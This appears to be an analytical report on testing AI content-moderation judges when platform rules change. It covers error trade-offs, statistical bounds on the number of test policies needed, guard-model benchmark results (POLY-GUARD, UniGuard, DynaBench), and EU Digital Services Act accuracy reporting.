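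The argument for tolerating missed violations is strongest where violations are rare. Good told the royal commission that roughly 0.02% of content is hateful conduct, according to Michael West Media's *How online hate speech slips through the cracks at Meta*. At that rate, a million posts would include about 200 violations. A judge with 80% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate would catch 160 of them and wrongly remove about 1,000 other posts. Good also described users who wrote "Zionist" as a code word for Jews to evade enforcement. A judge that removed every post containing the word would catch those users but would also remove a good deal of ordinary political argument.

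For the most severe categories, by contrast, under-enforcement is arguably worse than over-restriction. A platform can restore a wrongly removed post, but it can't undo an attack that a missed post helped to organise. On this view, a few extra wrongful removals under the rules on terrorism or drugs are acceptable if they reduce the number of missed violations.

But people also write about terrorism and drugs for good reasons, and over-restriction mostly harms them. 7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights group, examined 3,520 cases submitted by users. Hamit (2026), in *Report accuses Meta of systematically suppressing Palestinian content*, reports that Meta's policy on dangerous organisations accounted for 57% of the restrictions for which Meta gave a reason, and 71% in cases involving journalists. Submitted cases can't establish how often Meta wrongly restricts journalists, but they do show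 which rule these complaints most often involve. EFF's *Meta Must Stop Silencing Reproductive Health Information* (2026) warns that automated systems can mistake health education for drug sales. Meta took down the Facebook page of Women Help Women, which provides information about abortion, under its rule on prescription drugs, and later restored it.

The claim that wrongful removals are easy to reverse also depends on a working appeals process. Meta did not reply to nearly half of the 2,828 appeals that 7amleh filed for users. EFF therefore asks for more human review when automated systems flag health information or political expression. More review would reduce the harm from each mistake, but it requires the kind of staff that Meta has been cutting.

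Tolerating under-enforcement also harms some users more than others. If a platform waits for reports, the targets of abuse have to read it before anyone removes it. The old system took down Jewish users' replies to antisemitism, and now those users may have to report the antisemitism themselves. Meta doesn't track hateful conduct by the group it targets, according to The Australian Jewish News' *Platforms can’t measure antisemitism*, so its published averages can't show whether most missed violations target one group. The formula for the cut-off also adds up the harm from errors without regard to who suffers it.

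A rule change can also upset the balance a platform chose between wrongful removals and missed violations. In the million-post example, the judge made about one wrongful removal for every missed violation before the rule was loosened and more than two afterwards, although the cut-off stayed the same.

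## What a test with changing rules could certify

Before revising a policy, an operator can find out how a judge's errors might shift only by testing the judge under more than one policy. The number of policies limits what the operator can conclude, however many posts the test contains. An operator who tests a judge on 10,000 posts under four policies learns a lot about how it applies those four, but very little about how it would apply a fifth.

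### How many policies are enough?

Suppose a tester draws $n$ policies at random from all those a platform might adopt, and sets a pass mark for each, such as a maximum rate for each kind of error. Let $p$ be the share of all such policies on which the judge would fail. The judge passes on every policy in the sample with probability $(1-p)^n$. If that probability is below 5%, a perfect record would be an unlikely stroke of luck, so the tester can reject that value of $p$ with 95% confidence. The highest value that the tester can't reject is

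$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Policies in the test, all passed | Upper bound on the share of policies the judge would fail |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 28 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

GMP has four policies, and PolicyShiftBench has 28, of which 12 are held out. A judge that passed under all four of GMP's policies might still fail under half of new policies. If the judge fails once, the test needs 93 policies instead of 59 to keep the upper bound on the failure rate at 5%.

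Average scores have the same weakness. Suppose a judge's accuracy varies between policies with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the tester divides 2,000 posts among four policies, the average has a standard error of about 5 points, nearly all of it due to the choice of policies. Dividing the same 2,000 posts among 40 policies cuts the standard error to about 1.8 points.

DynaBench has a different policy for each of its 543 conversations, which is a good way to estimate average accuracy across policies. But one conversation per policy is too few to work out how many policies a judge would reach a pass mark on.

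### Benchmark policies are not future revisions

The bound holds only if the policies are independent draws from the revisions the platform will make. Usually one team writes all of a benchmark's policies in one style, and several may cover the same subject. PolicyShiftBench's 28 policies fall into seven risk categories. If a judge tended to pass or fail whole categories, the 28 policies would count as about seven independent ones, and the bound would be 35% instead of 10%.

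There is evidence that judges do succeed and fail in clusters. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, collected more than 150 real policy documents from eight domains, including social media, finance, law and cybersecurity. They extracted over 1,000 rules and had language models write examples that break each rule, along with similar examples that comply with it. They then tested 19 guard models. The table gives F1 in percent for five of them:

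| Judge | Messaging platforms | Data protection law (GDPR) | Finance | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard, using GPT-4o | 76.8 | 74.5 | 85.9 | 83.9 |
| WildGuard | 76.0 | 66.4 | 86.5 | 80.2 |
| MDJudge 2 | 73.7 | 81.7 | 76.9 | 89.1 |
| Granite Guardian 3B | 71.1 | 78.2 | 90.4 | 85.0 |
| LlamaGuard 4 | 62.1 | 6.0 | 58.5 | 83.5 |

LlamaGuard 4 also scored 65.9 on online communities and 64.7 on streaming services, close to its 62.1 on messaging platforms. A tester who tried it on only these three would have had no warning that it would score 6.0 on data protection. Its developers trained it on a fixed list of harms, so it failed partly because it was asked about rules outside that list. A judge is in the same position when its platform adds a new kind of rule.

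No model in the full comparison was best on every subject. LLM Guard led on social media, Granite Guardian on finance and MDJudge 2 on cybersecurity. A platform that moderates posts can ignore the finance results, but it would need to test its judge again if it added a marketplace or a payment service. Kang and colleagues didn't test the same content under different rules, so their results show how performance varies between subjects but not how it changes when the rules are revised.

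Future revisions may also be harder for a judge to apply than a random sample of existing policies. Platforms often change a rule because users have found a new form of abuse or a government has passed a new law, and such cases are the least likely to appear in the judge's training data.

Choosing the best of several judges weakens the bound further. A judge that would fail on 22% of policies has a 5% chance of passing on 12 in a row. If an operator tries ten such judges and their results are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes on all 12.

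### Training for the test

Developers can train a judge for a test with changing rules, as they can for a static one. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) started with a 0.6-billion-parameter guard model that could screen single prompts and replies. They rewrote 1,000 safety cases as longer conversations and as logs of AI agents using tools, to train the model to recognise the same problem in a different format. This training data contained no custom policies.

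They tested the result on DynaBench and on two benchmarks that use agents' logs. PolicyGuardBench pairs each log with a policy it may have broken, while ATBench has no custom policies. In a further experiment, the team added training examples made from the policies in PolicyGuardBench's own training set. The table shows F1 in percent:

| Judge | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench | ATBench |
|---|---|---|---|
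| UniGuard-0.6B | 64.78 | 74.93 | 66.40 |
| UniGuard-0.6B with added policies | 70.26 | 75.32 | 66.54 |
| PolicyGuard-4B | 87.59 | 72.00 | 7.05 |
| DynaGuard-4B | 59.25 | 75.50 | 60.47 |
| GPT-5.2 | 81.79 | 76.90 | 66.52 |

The added policies raised the score on PolicyGuardBench by 5.5 points but barely changed the scores on ATBench and DynaBench. ATBench is less informative here, because a model can do well on it without reading a custom policy. DynaBench does require reading one, so a general improvement in following rules should have raised that score too. There may have been little room for improvement, since even GPT-5.2 scored only two points higher than UniGuard. Pham and colleagues expected the gain on PolicyGuardBench, because its training and test policies come from the same domain.

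PolicyGuard-4B and DynaGuard-4B show a larger gap. Each model comes from the team that built the benchmark with the matching name. PolicyGuard-4B leads DynaGuard-4B by 28 points on PolicyGuardBench but trails it by 3.5 on DynaBench. An operator who chose a judge from one benchmark's results would get the one that scores worse on the other.

A rising score may reflect something other than better rule-following. Before Pham and colleagues added any custom policies, their training had raised the model's score on PolicyGuardBench from 4.26 to 64.78. Most of that gain probably came from learning to read agents' logs. The team doesn't claim that the model would cope with entirely new policies.

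### A stronger test

A better test would combine several parts, because a judge can pass each of them for the wrong reason:

| Part of the test | Failure it detects |
|---|---|
| Flip pairs, from both looser and tighter rules | The judge gives the same verdict whatever the policy |
| Posts whose correct verdict stays the same | The judge changes verdicts that the revision should not affect |
| Reworded rules with the same meaning | The judge reacts to the wording instead of the meaning |
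| Held-out policies from real revision histories | The judge has learned the benchmark's style of policy |
| Separate limits for over-restriction and under-enforcement | The judge reduces one error by making more of the other |
| Fresh human labels after each revision | The judge or the gold labels still follow the old rules |

The Policy Shift Score already covers flip pairs. Archived community rules on Reddit provide real revision histories, and the old and new versions of a rule can serve as the two policies in a flip pair. The tester would have the judge rule on each post under the old text, the new text and a couple of rewordings of the new text. Suppose the coding forum replaced its ban on insults about looks with a ban on cruel ones. The correct verdict on the mild potato comment would change from "remove" to "allow", and the judge should return "allow" however the tester phrased the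 new rule.

The revisions should be more recent than the judge's training data. Otherwise the judge may have seen the new rules, or moderators' discussions of them, before the test. Using recent revisions would also have made it harder for PolicyShiftGuard's developers to prepare it for the test, since it scored much lower on policies it hadn't trained on.

Missed violations and mistaken flags need separate limits because many judges already make one kind of error more than the other. In Kang and colleagues' social media tests, precision averaged 0.70 across all models, while recall averaged 0.48. With a single limit on total errors, a judge could miss many violations and still pass if it rarely flagged anything by mistake.

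People have to supply the fresh labels. DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* points out that counts of an automated system's own actions can't show how often it was wrong. Some of the labelled posts should also date from after the revision, because users will have changed what they post.

If the judge can send uncertain posts to human reviewers, the tester also has to record how many it sends. On the DynaBench cases it decided, Pham and colleagues' model had a higher F1 without their calibration method than with it, 85.4 compared with 82.3. But the uncalibrated version decided only 41% of all the cases, compared with 76% for the calibrated one. The team had set the cut-offs so that both versions would decide at least 80% of cases in the development data. A platform that planned its staffing around that 80% could have far too few reviewers once its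 judge had to apply unfamiliar rules.

### How large would the test be for one forum?

To claim with 95% confidence that its judge would fail on at most 5% of revisions, the coding forum would need to test the judge on 59 revisions and have it pass them all. A Reddit community's rules go an average of 378 days without a change in wording, so at that pace a single community would take 61 years to produce 59 revisions. The forum would therefore have to borrow revisions from other communities, and its claim would apply to revisions like theirs.

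For each revision, the forum could use 150 posts: 50 whose correct verdict changes, 50 that both versions of the rules allow and 50 that both versions forbid. The judge passes if it makes at most 10 errors in each group. This sets separate limits for over-restriction and under-enforcement. A revision that loosens one rule and tightens another needs a second group of 50 posts whose verdict changes.

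A good judge would rarely fail these limits by chance. A judge with a true error rate of 5% in every group would pass on all 59 revisions more than 99% of the time. At 10%, it would pass on all of them only about 19% of the time, because chance errors could push it over a limit in any of the 177 groups.

If two people label each post under both the old and new rules, and each label takes a minute, the work comes to:

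| Revisions | Bound on failures | Posts | Labels | Hours of labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 1,800 | 7,200 | 120 |
| 28 | 10% | 4,200 | 16,800 | 280 |
| 59 | 5% | 8,850 | 35,400 | 590 |

Settling disagreements would add to this, but finding the flipped posts would probably take longer than labelling them. If a revision changes the correct verdict on 2% of posts, someone has to read about 2,500 posts to find 50, or 147,500 for all 59 revisions. A keyword search would be faster but would mostly find the obvious cases. The rewordings need no new labels, though someone has to check that they preserve the meaning.

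Allowing ten errors in 50 is far too lenient for ordinary harmless posts. On a real forum, a judge that wrongly removed even 1% of them would cause many complaints. Fifty posts are too few to measure a rate that low, but the forum can pool the posts that both versions allow from all 59 revisions, which gives 2,950. If these are typical posts and the judge wrongly removed none of them, the upper bound on its error rate would be about 0.1%. That figure would be too optimistic if errors cluster in a few revisions.

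A large platform could afford all this, and several small ones could share the cost. Checking only the forum's next revision takes much less work. The check needs 150 posts, and if the forum has kept the old labels, two people can add the new ones in five hours once someone has found the posts.

### Can quick repairs replace advance testing?

Some people who build these systems put less weight on advance testing. Willner (2026), in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, argues that an operator who finds a fault in a policy-conditioned judge can rewrite the policy instead of retraining a model. His example is a judge that detects requests to undress or sexualise real people in photos. He built it in about an hour using real requests from X, spending half the time on a first draft and half on difficult cases.

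If repairs are that quick, a fault does less damage. Suppose a badly written rule causes 100 wrongful removals a day and the operator notices after two days. An operator who can rewrite the rule in an hour will have wrongly removed about 200 posts. If the fix takes a month of retraining, the total is over 3,000. On this view, it makes more sense to invest in finding and fixing faults than in predicting them.

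Willner co-founded Zentropi, which is developing a platform for this kind of moderation, so he has a commercial interest in the argument. He writes that he hadn't tested the new judge on a second dataset and expected somewhat lower accuracy there. He also says evaluation is difficult, partly because most public benchmarks don't disclose the guidelines their labellers followed.

The main objection is that every repair is a policy edit, and an edit can change verdicts that the operator meant to leave alone. Palla and colleagues found that verdicts changed even between wordings that were almost equally accurate. They recommend testing a range of plausible wordings and keeping a "prompt genealogy", a log of each edit and the reason for it, but admit that documenting every small change would be a burden. An operator who makes ten quick repairs a month has ten versions to test.

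If an operator keeps editing the policy until the judge passes on the same 150 posts, the final wording may not work well on others. The normal way to catch this is to test on a second dataset, which Willner had not yet done.

Quick repair also depends on someone noticing the fault. Users whose posts disappear have a reason to complain, but nobody is notified when the judge misses a violation. An operator who relies on complaints would tend to fix over-restriction first and could leave under-enforcement in place for months.

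Willner's argument is still a good reason for many platforms not to pay for 59 revisions. A forum that can correct its policy within hours can tolerate a judge that fails on one revision in ten, as long as the forum runs the 150-post check for each revision. The argument is weaker for content such as terrorist recruitment, where the harm may be done before anyone edits the policy.

### Uses for static benchmarks

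A static benchmark is still an easy way to reject weak judges. If a judge can't apply the platform's current policy with the full text in its prompt, there is little reason to expect it to apply the next one. In the simulated revision at Xiaohongshu, the systems that were weakest before the change were also weakest after it. The operator should test judges on the platform's own policy, not a general safety benchmark, and set a minimum score instead of simply picking the highest scorer.

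The other use is to detect unintended changes in the judge's verdicts. After a model update or a policy edit, the operator can rerun the judge on posts whose correct verdict should not have changed. The old labels are still valid for these posts, so the operator doesn't need to label them again.

Comparing verdicts post by post makes this check more sensitive than comparing scores. Suppose an update to the forum's judge lowers its accuracy on 2,000 posts from 95% to 94%. If the two scores came from separate samples, a one-point gap could easily be chance. But because both versions judged the same posts, the operator can count the verdicts that changed, and might find that 40 went from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right. If the update had made no difference on average, a split that uneven would occur about 1% of the time.

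Kang and colleagues found a change of this kind between versions of Llama Guard. On rules taken from Instagram, average F1 over 23 categories rose from 0.294 for the first version to 0.605 for the fourth. But F1 for hate speech fell from 0.777 for the third version to 0.734 for the fourth. A platform that upgraded because of the better average might not have noticed that its judge had become worse at one of its most common tasks.

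### What EU law requires platforms to report

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Very large platforms, those with at least 45 million users in the EU, must report every six months and break the accuracy figures down by official EU language. Other services must report yearly, but small companies are exempt unless they run a very large platform.

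The law doesn't define accuracy. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) warned that plain accuracy is unsuitable when violations are rare, and added that the law doesn't specify which data or correct answers a platform should use. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) partly addressed this with standard templates, which platforms have had to follow since July 2025. Platforms must now report accuracy, precision and recall for each type of moderation system and describe how they calculated them. The instructions for these figures don't prescribe a common test set.

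Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the first reports under the new templates, from eight large platforms. Several of the figures bear out the warning about accuracy:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 |
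| YouTube, user content | 0.9892 | 0.8635 | 0.0015 |

Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100%, but by its own figures its systems miss nearly half of the violations. If YouTube's three figures come from the same sample, about 1.1% of that sample broke the rules, and a system that removed nothing would have had almost the same accuracy. The platforms may have measured recall differently, so the table is a poor basis for ranking them. Only Facebook and Instagram provided figures for all 24 official languages.

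The reporting requirements barely cover rule changes. Platforms have to explain "substantive changes" that alter how they calculate or define the reported numbers, or that would have changed previously reported numbers. This could include a revision that redefines what counts as a violation. But the instructions for the accuracy figures don't require separate results for before and after a revision, or for the posts it affects.

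A half-yearly average can therefore hide a rule change that the judge handled badly. Suppose a platform loosens a rule on 1 November and its judge keeps removing the newly permitted posts, so its precision falls from 90% to 60%. If the number of removals per day stays the same, the report for July to December will show precision of about 80%.
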